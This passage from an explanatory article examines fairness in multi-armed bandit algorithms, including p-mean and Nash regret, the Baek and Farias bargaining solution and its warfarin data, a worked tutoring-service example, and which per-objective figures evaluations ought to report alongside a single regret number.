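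Krishna, John and colleagues (2024), in *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits*, generalize the measure with a parameter p that sets how much the worst-off rounds count:

p-mean regret = μ⋆ − ((1/T) · sum over rounds of E[μ(a_t)]^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is average regret, and as p approaches zero it becomes Nash regret. Lower values give still more influence to people with low expected rewards, until only the worst-off person counts. For P with the faulty exercise and a lottery, the results are:

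| p | Regret per student |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 0.026 |
| Approaching 0 (Nash regret) | 0.031 |
| −1 | 0.038 |
| Approaching −∞ (worst-off student) | 0.217 |

The last figure would be the same after a million students, because the first student can't benefit from results that nobody has collected yet.

The algorithms for these measures start with a period of random exploration, so that nobody is certain to get a bad arm. Barman and colleagues then use an upper confidence bound (UCB) whose bonus shrinks when an arm's average reward is low. Their algorithm's Nash regret is at most of order √(K log T / T), which is almost the best possible rate even for average regret. However, the basic version would assign arms at random to about 8,000 of the tutoring service's 10,000 students. Krishna and colleagues use an ordinary UCB policy after the exploration, but their proof requires every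 arm's mean reward to be at least a certain minimum. With three arms and 10,000 rounds, that minimum is above 1, which is higher than any quiz score can be.

Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, remove that requirement by using the results to decide when to stop exploring. Their algorithm explores until some arm has a clearly positive mean and enough pulls to estimate it well, then runs a UCB policy. It also works for normally distributed rewards, which can be negative individually as long as their means aren't. For the tutoring service, their formulas give an exploration period of roughly 220 to 880 students if quiz scores have a noise parameter of 0.15, and roughly 2,500 to 9,800 if results are pass-or-fail.

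This algorithm's Nash regret is again of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors and the number of arms. For p below zero, the bound grows quickly as p falls. With three arms, it is 45 times larger at p = −5 than at p = −1. Sarkar and colleagues call this "no free fairness", although they have not proved that the increase is unavoidable. In their simulations, regret also rose as p fell. For values of p down to −1, this rise was inevitable because the algorithm behaves identically throughout that range and the p-mean of any fixed set of rewards gets smaller as p falls, so that part of the experiment is not evidence that fairness makes learning harder.

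All these measures average over rounds, not over objectives or stakeholders. If the service gives B to everyone, every student has an expected overall score of 0.60, and average regret, Nash regret and p-mean regret are all zero, but Ana and Ben each have a personal regret of 1,600.

### Groups that share what they learn

When the people who arrive belong to different groups, some groups may do more of the exploring than others. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, study a learner that serves several groups with different sets of available arms. They measure each group's regret against the best arm available to that group.

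Their simplest example has two groups, Low and High, and three arms. Both groups can use a shared arm with a mean reward of 0. Low also has an arm with a mean of 0.5, and High has one with a mean of 0.7. In the simulation, the two groups arrive equally often and rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The shared arm is the worse choice for both groups, but the learner has to try it to find that out.

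By the Lai–Robbins argument, Low on its own would have to try the shared arm about 8 ln T times, losing 0.5 each time, for a regret of 4 ln T. High needs less evidence because its alternative is better by a wider margin, so it would try the shared arm about 4.1 ln T times, for a regret of 2.9 ln T. If the groups share their data, 8 ln T trials are enough for both. Each trial adds 0.5 to the total regret if a member of Low makes it and 0.7 if a member of High does, so total regret is lowest when Low makes them all.

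| Regret divided by ln T | Each group alone | Lowest total regret | Bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.98 |
| High | 2.86 | 0 | 1.43 |
| Total | 6.86 | 4.00 | 4.41 |

In the second column, High gets all the benefit from the shared data and Low gets none. Baek and Farias prove that this happens generally in their model. If one group's best available arm has a lower mean than every other group's, a policy with the lowest possible long-run regret leaves that group no better off than if it had learned alone, apart from amounts that grow more slowly than ln T. "Disadvantaged" here refers only to the rewards available to the group, not necessarily to its position in society.

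KL-UCB, an ordinary policy, produces this outcome without deliberately using the groups' identities. It tries the shared arm whenever that arm's upper confidence bound is higher than that of the arriving group's other arm. The shared arm's bound rises slowly and passes 0.5 before 0.7, so a member of Low tries the arm first. The new result lowers the bound again, so it almost never gets high enough for High to try the arm.

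The conflict disappears if the shared arm is the best one for Low, because Low then plays it anyway and High learns from the results without adding to anyone's regret.

#### The bargaining solution

Baek and Farias look for a fairer division in bargaining theory. They measure each group's gain as the reduction in its regret compared with learning alone, and maximize the product of the gains. John Nash showed that this is the only solution with four properties:

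- No other solution makes someone better off without making anyone worse off.
- People in identical positions get identical gains.
- Changing the unit or zero point of a person's utility doesn't change the outcome.
- Removing options that the solution didn't use doesn't change it either.

In the example, the product is largest when High makes about 26% of the trials. Both groups then do better than they would alone. Total regret is 10% above the minimum in the long run, and was 4.7% above it in a simulation with 3,000 rounds, averaged over 500 runs.

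Their algorithm, PF-UCB, repeatedly estimates the fair division of trials. When someone arrives, it looks for an available arm that has the highest upper confidence bound for some group and that the arriving group has tried less than its fair share. If it finds one, it plays that arm. Otherwise, it plays the arm that currently looks best for the arriving group.

The price of fairness is the fraction of the total savings from sharing data that the groups give up for fairness. In the simulation it was 6.5%. On randomly generated problems, the median fell from 7.3% with three groups to 1.5% with fifty, but on problems built to be unfavorable, it rose from 33% to 52%. If all G groups could gain equally from cooperation, the bargaining solution keeps at least a fraction of order 1/√G of the savings, while maximizing the smallest gain guarantees only a fraction of order 1/G.

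#### The warfarin study

Baek and Farias also applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies widely between patients. They used data on 5,700 patients, including the dose that doctors eventually found for each patient. The learner used five patient characteristics to choose among three dose levels. One analysis grouped the patients by race and another by age. The figures below are again long-run regrets divided by ln T.

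| Group | Alone | Lowest total regret | Bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race group 1 | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race group 2 | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race group 3 | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All race groups | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Age group 1 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| Age group 2 | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| All age groups | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

Race groups 2 and 3 would have had almost the same regret without sharing data. Under the policy with the lowest total regret, sharing reduces group 2's regret by about 69 and group 3's by less than 8. Under the bargaining solution, it reduces group 2's by about 49 and group 3's by nearly 25, and total regret is only 1% higher. When the groups are defined by age, the bargaining solution raises total regret by 2% but changes how the benefit is divided much less. Baek and Farias suggest that the age groups may have less to learn from each other.

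Baek and Farias calculated the regrets from a linear model fitted to the data, for runs long enough that only the ln T term matters. No patients received doses from either policy. The study is good evidence that two policies with nearly equal total regret can divide it very differently among groups, but weaker evidence about how much any group would lose in a real trial of a few thousand patients.

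### Bargaining from existing practice

Ana and Ben can use the same bargaining rule, with the old exercise as the outcome if they fail to agree. Compared with it, each student who gets A gains Ana 0.11 and costs Ben 0.16. Each student who gets B costs Ana 0.05 and gains Ben 0.10. C is much worse for Ana, and the solution doesn't use it. If a fraction a of students get A and the rest get B, the product of the gains is

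(0.16·a − 0.05) · (0.10 − 0.26·a)

This is largest at a = 0.349. Call the policy that gives A to 35% of students and B to 65% policy M.

| Policy | Scalarized regret | Ana's regret | Ben's regret | Ana's gain over the old exercise | Ben's gain over the old exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 | −500 | 1,000 |
| P | 40 | 1,640 | 1,640 | −540 | 960 |
| M | 175 | 1,040 | 2,510 | 60 | 90 |
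| Old exercise | 250 | 1,100 | 2,600 | 0 | 0 |

M is the only policy in the table that makes both Ana and Ben better off than they were, but at equal weights its regret is more than four times P's. M also meets the guarantees based on the old exercise. So does the policy that gives A to 31.25% of students, which has a higher total but leaves Ana where she started and gives the whole improvement to Ben.

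M requires the service to know the means already. If the service first had to test each exercise on 400 students, giving A to 3,934 students over the year could still leave both stakeholders ahead, but the gains would shrink to about 25 for Ana and 41 for Ben. The service would also have trouble finding the right proportion. Without the test, both gain only if between 31.25% and 38.5% of students get A. If scores on each half of the quiz have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are uncorrelated, then with 400 results per exercise, the standard error of Ana's estimated gain per student under M is about 0.006, roughly the same size as the gain itself.

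### Why the rules disagree

Someone who wants to minimize the largest personal regret would choose P, where it is 1,640, over M, where it is 2,510. Someone using the bargaining rule would choose M over P, because Ana would reject P in favor of the old exercise. Both would agree on every number in the table, so further experiments with the exercises can't settle which rule is right.

One disagreement is over where to measure utility from. The product of utilities selects B when measured from a score of zero and M when measured from the old exercise. M protects Ana from a loss but also preserves most of her advantage, giving her an average utility of 0.656 and Ben 0.509. If the old exercise had favored word problems by the same amount, the solution would have been 35% C and 65% B, and Ben would have had the advantage. He can reasonably ask why an exercise that someone chose years ago should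 decide how the service divides the benefits now. Ana can reply that her students already have those benefits and she has no reason to agree to a change that takes them away.

Baek and Farias start from what each group could achieve alone. If Ana and Ben could each leave and choose an exercise for their own school, Ana would choose A and Ben would choose C. No shared policy would be better for either of them than choosing alone, so they would gain nothing by bargaining.

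The choice of zero matters even when nobody mentions existing practice. Suppose Ana counts only the part of a score above 0.50, while Ben still counts from zero. Maximizing the product of their utilities then means choosing A for 84% of students. Ana would therefore benefit from exaggerating how much her students need.

The rules also differ in whether they compare one person's utility with another's. Minimizing the largest regret treats a point lost by Ana as equal to a point lost by Ben. If Ben's points were worth half as much, the rule would no longer select B for everyone and would give A to about 28% of students. The generalized Gini index also relies on this kind of comparison to determine who is worse off. The bargaining rule would still select M, because halving Ben's gains halves the product for every policy. It therefore doesn't need to compare Ana's points with Ben's, but without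 that comparison it can't give extra help to whichever of them is worse off.

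## What should be reported besides a single regret figure?

Neither Ana nor Ben can work out their own gains or losses from a report that P has a regret of 40. Readers of evaluations on real data often have the same difficulty.

### Evaluations on recorded data

Izri and colleagues tested UCB-min, which uses the smaller of two exploration bonuses, in a simulator built from 1.38 million answers by 4,918 students. The arms were five levels of question difficulty, and the policies ran for 200 students with 300 questions each. In one version, the reward was the equal-weight average of three scores: whether the student answered correctly, how close the question was to the student's level, and how close it was to the level at which the student had been failing.

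UCB-min had a regret of 37.7 in this version, almost the same as the regret of the two policies it combines. A teacher could not tell from this figure whether students had answered fewer questions correctly or had received questions at the wrong level. Of the three scores, only the first is a student's result, while the other two come from a formula that compares difficulty levels.

Another version averaged correct answers with a score for attempting questions above the student's level, and UCB-min's regret there was only 20.4. But Izri and colleagues found that the simulated students mastered more difficulty levels in the version with a regret of 37.7. Each version has its own reward and best arm, so their regrets are not comparable, and the lower one does not mean that students were better served. Equal weights also affected students differently. A student already at level 5 always scores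 zero for attempting harder questions, so the average rewards that student only for correct answers.

Izri and colleagues also tested recommendations for groups of film viewers and video game players, giving equal weight to how much members liked a category and how closely they agreed. Suppose 19 of 20 members rate a category 5 and one rates it 1. The average rating is 4.8, and two randomly chosen members differ by 0.4 on average, which gives an agreement score of 4.6 out of 5. The category scores 4.7 overall, the same as one that everybody rates 4.4. The person who gave the 1 could not tell from the group's regret which of the two categories was recommended. The researchers left testing other weights on real data to future work, although their simulation had shown that changing the weights can reverse the ranking of policies.

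Guan and Xu used no weights, and they measured fairness regret as well as Pareto regret. For fairness regret, they took each arm's lowest mean across the objectives and compared the chosen arm's value with the highest value among the arms. In their Spotify data, the arms are music genres and the objectives are six track features, such as popularity, energy and loudness. In their KuaiRec data, the arms are videos and each objective is how much of a video one of 26 user groups watched. They ran each policy for a million rounds on sets of ten arms.

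The table compares their algorithm with the lowest figure among three other policies, which is not always from the same policy in both columns.

| Data and type of set | Pareto regret, new algorithm | Pareto regret, best of the others | Fairness regret, new algorithm | Fairness regret, best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify, costly near-misses | 3.05 | 338 | 127,000 | 107,000 |
| Spotify, cheap near-misses | 0.12 | 27 | 140,000 | 155,000 |
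| Spotify, clearly separated arms | 0.69 | 408 | 223,000 | 125,000 |
| KuaiRec, costly near-misses | 8.0 | 13.4 | 28,500 | 19,500 |
| KuaiRec, cheap near-misses | 0.19 | 3.0 | 16,700 | 22,700 |
| KuaiRec, clearly separated arms | 7.5 | 8.7 | 12 | 15 |

The new algorithm has the lowest Pareto regret in all six rows, but another policy has lower fairness regret in three of them. In the third row, the new algorithm's Pareto regret over the entire run is less than 1, but its lowest objective is on average 0.22 below the best minimum available in each round, on a scale from 0 to 1.

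Part of the advantage of Guan and Xu's algorithm in Pareto regret probably comes from tuning. They chose the width of its confidence intervals on separate validation sets, and the intervals they chose were at most a tenth as wide as their proof requires. The other policies kept the settings from their original papers. On real data, with tuning, the algorithm's Pareto regret was about 380 to 2,800 times lower than Pareto UCB1's. In simulations without tuning, it was 5 to 40 times lower.

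A listener could learn little from the Spotify results, because higher values of every feature count as better, and not everyone wants louder music. The KuaiRec objectives correspond to groups of people, but fairness regret does not identify the group with the lowest result. That group may change from round to round, so no group can work out its own loss from fairness regret.

Several years earlier, researchers at Spotify had compared policies on separate metrics, including clicks, streaming time and the number of songs played. Mehrotra and Carterette (2020), in *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 3*, describe these music recommendation experiments by Mehrotra, Xue and Lalmas. A learner that optimized all the metrics did better on each one than a learner that optimized that metric alone. When the researchers added a business objective, with exposure by gender as the example, that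 objective improved significantly without a loss in the user metrics. These results are averages, so an individual artist could not tell from them whether their own exposure had risen or fallen.

The learner combined the metrics with a generalized Gini function. *Contextual bandits with concave rewards, and an application to fair ranking* (2022) describes the version for rewards, which gives larger weights to lower numbers, so the units matter. If a user clicks twice and listens for 30 minutes, clicks get the larger weight, but recording the time as 0.5 hours would give listening time the larger weight, unless the researchers rescale the metrics first.

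### Field deployments

A later Spotify study, *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025), tested a bandit on live users against a method based on their previous 90 days of activity. The rate at which users streamed recommended podcasts rose by 36.6%, and the rate for music and podcasts together rose by 3.93%. Separate figures are more informative than a combined score. But a musician would also want the figure for music alone, which could have fallen while the overall rate rose.

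*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella and Murphy, 2022) describes a reward for an app that prompts people to brush their teeth. The reward balances brushing quality against the burden on the user, and the researchers tuned that balance in a simulator. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's later use in a registered trial. If the combined reward rose, a patient could not tell from it whether people were brushing better or just getting fewer prompts.

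A much fuller report comes from CK-12, a US non-profit that offers free online science courses. When a student answers a question wrongly, the system gives some help, such as a hint or a paragraph from the lesson, and the student tries again. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, trained a policy to choose the help for each question, using this reward:

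0.4 · (1 if the second attempt is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.6 · (the student's estimated ability over the whole session)

The researchers gave out help at random and recorded the results. They then compared 11 pairs of weights on 178 biology questions where the type of help detectably affected ability, and worked with subject experts to choose 0.4 and 0.6.

In a 2023 experiment, about 166,000 practice sessions were randomly assigned to either the learned policy or random help. In biology, the learned policy raised correct second attempts from 58.5% to 68.3%, average ability from 0.87 to 1.01, and completed sessions from 67.6% to 71.2%. All three averages improved in all six courses.

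Schmucker and colleagues reported results for each outcome with 95% confidence intervals. In physics, their figures imply that correct second attempts rose by 4.0 ± 1.6 percentage points, while the combined reward rose by 0.052 ± 0.069. A reader who saw only the combined reward would miss the clear improvement in second attempts.

The published weights also don't fully describe how the system makes its choices. Ability varies so much between students that hundreds of results per option are often too few to show which kind of help improves ability most. The training algorithm therefore uses the combined reward only if the option with the highest combined reward significantly outperforms the best option for second attempts. Otherwise it chooses by second attempts alone.

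Random help is a weak baseline as well. On the recorded biology data, the learned policy raised the rate of correct second attempts by 11.3 percentage points over random help. On questions that had a paragraph to show, it was only 5.8 points better than always showing the paragraph. The live results also leave out the correct second attempts lost while the data was being collected, which cumulative regret would count. If the 11.3-point difference applied to all of the roughly 3.3 million recorded cases of random help in biology, the learned policy would have produced about 370,000 more correct second attempts.

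The researchers also tested whether tailoring help to individual students improved results. Out of about 7,500 types of help for particular questions, tailoring significantly improved second attempts for three and ability for one. This is good evidence that the same help suits most students on these questions, most of which test recall. But we can't infer from this how to help students who would weight the two outcomes differently.

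### What to report

Each of the following additions to a regret figure would expose a fault that the figure can hide:

- The units and weights, and who chose them. When Izri and colleagues divided the film ratings by five, a policy that had done much worse than UCB1 became competitive, because UCB1's exploration bonus did not shrink with the ratings. The report should also state where a system departs from its stated weights, as CK-12's does.
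- The total on each objective, with a confidence interval. This reveals when a gain on one objective has paid for a loss on another, and whether either change is larger than the noise.
- The gain over existing practice on each objective. This reveals a loss that a better overall score conceals. Using existing practice as the baseline also prevents a policy from looking good only because the researchers compared it with random choice.
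- Regret across a range of weights. On one of CK-12's biology questions, a hint has the highest average reward if the weight on second attempts is below about 0.57, and a paragraph has the highest above that. A single regret figure does not reveal how close the chosen weights are to such a boundary.
- The regret of the worst-off stakeholder, by that person's own weights. The report should identify the stakeholder and also give their gain over existing practice, since the person with the largest regret may not be the one who has lost most from the change.
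- The spread between runs. In Guan and Xu's Spotify data with costly near-misses, one of the rival policies had an average Pareto regret of 338 and a spread of about 1,500. It ended on a Pareto-optimal arm in 98.3% of its 60 runs, or all but one. A single very bad run could account for most of that spread.

### The list applied to the tutoring service

The service has 10,000 students. It marks each half of the quiz from 0 to 1 and weights the halves equally. Scores on each half have a standard deviation of 0.2, and scores on the two halves are uncorrelated. The totals and regrets below are expected values. The 95% margins on the gains are what the service would get if it estimated the gains from one year of data, comparing its 10,000 students with a separate 10,000 who did the old exercise.

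| Measure | Old exercise | P | Q | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation total | 7,000 | 5,960 | 6,480 | 7,050 |
| Word-problem total | 4,500 | 5,960 | 5,360 | 4,600 |
| Gain on calculation | 0 | −1,040 ± 55 | −520 ± 55 | 50 ± 55 |
| Gain on word problems | 0 | 1,460 ± 55 | 860 ± 55 | 100 ± 55 |
| Regret at equal weights | 250 | 40 | 80 | 175 |
| Ana's regret (weight of 0.8 on calculation) | 1,100 | 1,640 | 1,344 | 1,040 |
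| Ben's regret (weight of 0.2 on calculation) | 2,600 | 1,640 | 2,016 | 2,510 |
| Largest personal regret | 2,600 | 1,640 | 2,016 | 2,510 |
| Weights on calculation that rank it first | none | below 0.536 | 0.536 to 0.571 | above 0.571 |
| Standard deviation of each total between runs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

M is the only new policy that doesn't lose on either half, but its gain on calculation is smaller than the margin of error, so one year's results might not confirm it. M is also given the mean scores at the start, and its gains would shrink by more than half if the service had to test the exercises first.

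The last row is the same for every policy because quiz scores give P and Q enough information to choose B in almost every run. With pass-or-fail results, P settles on A or C in 13% of runs, and its regret is 480 either way. But with the same average scores on each half, P's calculation total would be 8,600 if it settled on A and 2,440 if it settled on C, and the standard deviation of that total would rise from 20 to about 1,100.

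### Objections

More figures give researchers more opportunity to report only the favorable ones. Each of the three new policies ranks first in at least one row of the table, so a supporter of any of them could report only the rows that favor it.

But a report with a single regret figure has the same weakness if researchers can choose the weights after seeing the results. P has the lowest regret when the weight on calculation is 0.50, Q when it is 0.55, and M when it is 0.60. The service can prevent this by fixing its weights, the range to test, the stakeholders and the baseline in advance, and publishing every row. It should also name one main outcome, because the more outcomes it tests, the more likely one is to improve by chance. Schmucker and colleagues followed part of this procedure by choosing their weights on recorded data before testing the policy in new sessions.

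To pick one policy, the service needs a decision rule as well as the ten-row table, but the rule doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Kalagarla (2026) describes experiments in which a company maximizes a primary metric, such as revenue, while secondary metrics only have to meet minimum thresholds. The tutoring service would choose P if it only maximized its equal-weight score, but M if it also required that neither half fall below the old exercise. Ana and Ben can't tell from the table which rule is right, but they can see what they would give up under each rule.

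Kalagarla expresses the thresholds as probabilities, which accounts for uncertainty. If the service estimated M's gain on calculation at 50 ± 55 and the service had no earlier evidence, the probability of a real gain would be about 96%. M would pass a 95% threshold but fail a 99% one. Someone still has to choose the threshold and the primary metric.

A full table may also be too long to read. With KuaiRec's 26 user groups, a table of four policies would contain 104 totals, even before adding gains or regrets. The service could put the complete figures in a data file and print only the results that affect the choice.

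In many cases the weights make little difference, and one sentence can report that. Across all 1,336 biology questions that Schmucker and colleagues evaluated, the policies they trained for four different goals had nearly the same results, with 66.0% to 66.6% correct second attempts and average ability between 0.101 and 0.105. The weights mattered more on the 178 questions where help had a detectable effect on ability. Correct second attempts on these questions ranged from 60.6% to 67.2% and ability from 0.250 to 0.332, so those results need to be reported separately.

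With two objectives, the service can list the ranges of weights in which each policy ranks first, as the table does. With 26, there are too many combinations to list, but it can still report how much weight would have to move from one objective to another to reverse the ranking of two policies:

smallest shift = (the leading policy's lead at the stated weights) / (its largest lead on any objective − its smallest)

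A policy's lead is negative on any objective where the policy is behind. The formula holds only if enough weight can be taken from the objective with the largest lead. Otherwise, the rest has to come from other objectives, and the shift is larger.

At equal weights, P leads Q by 40. P is 600 ahead on word problems and 520 behind on calculation, so the smallest shift is 40 / 1,120, or about 0.036. P's lead over the old exercise is more robust, with a smallest shift of 0.084. For M and the old exercise, the formula gives 1.5, which is more than the total weight of 1, so no choice of weights would put the old exercise ahead of M.
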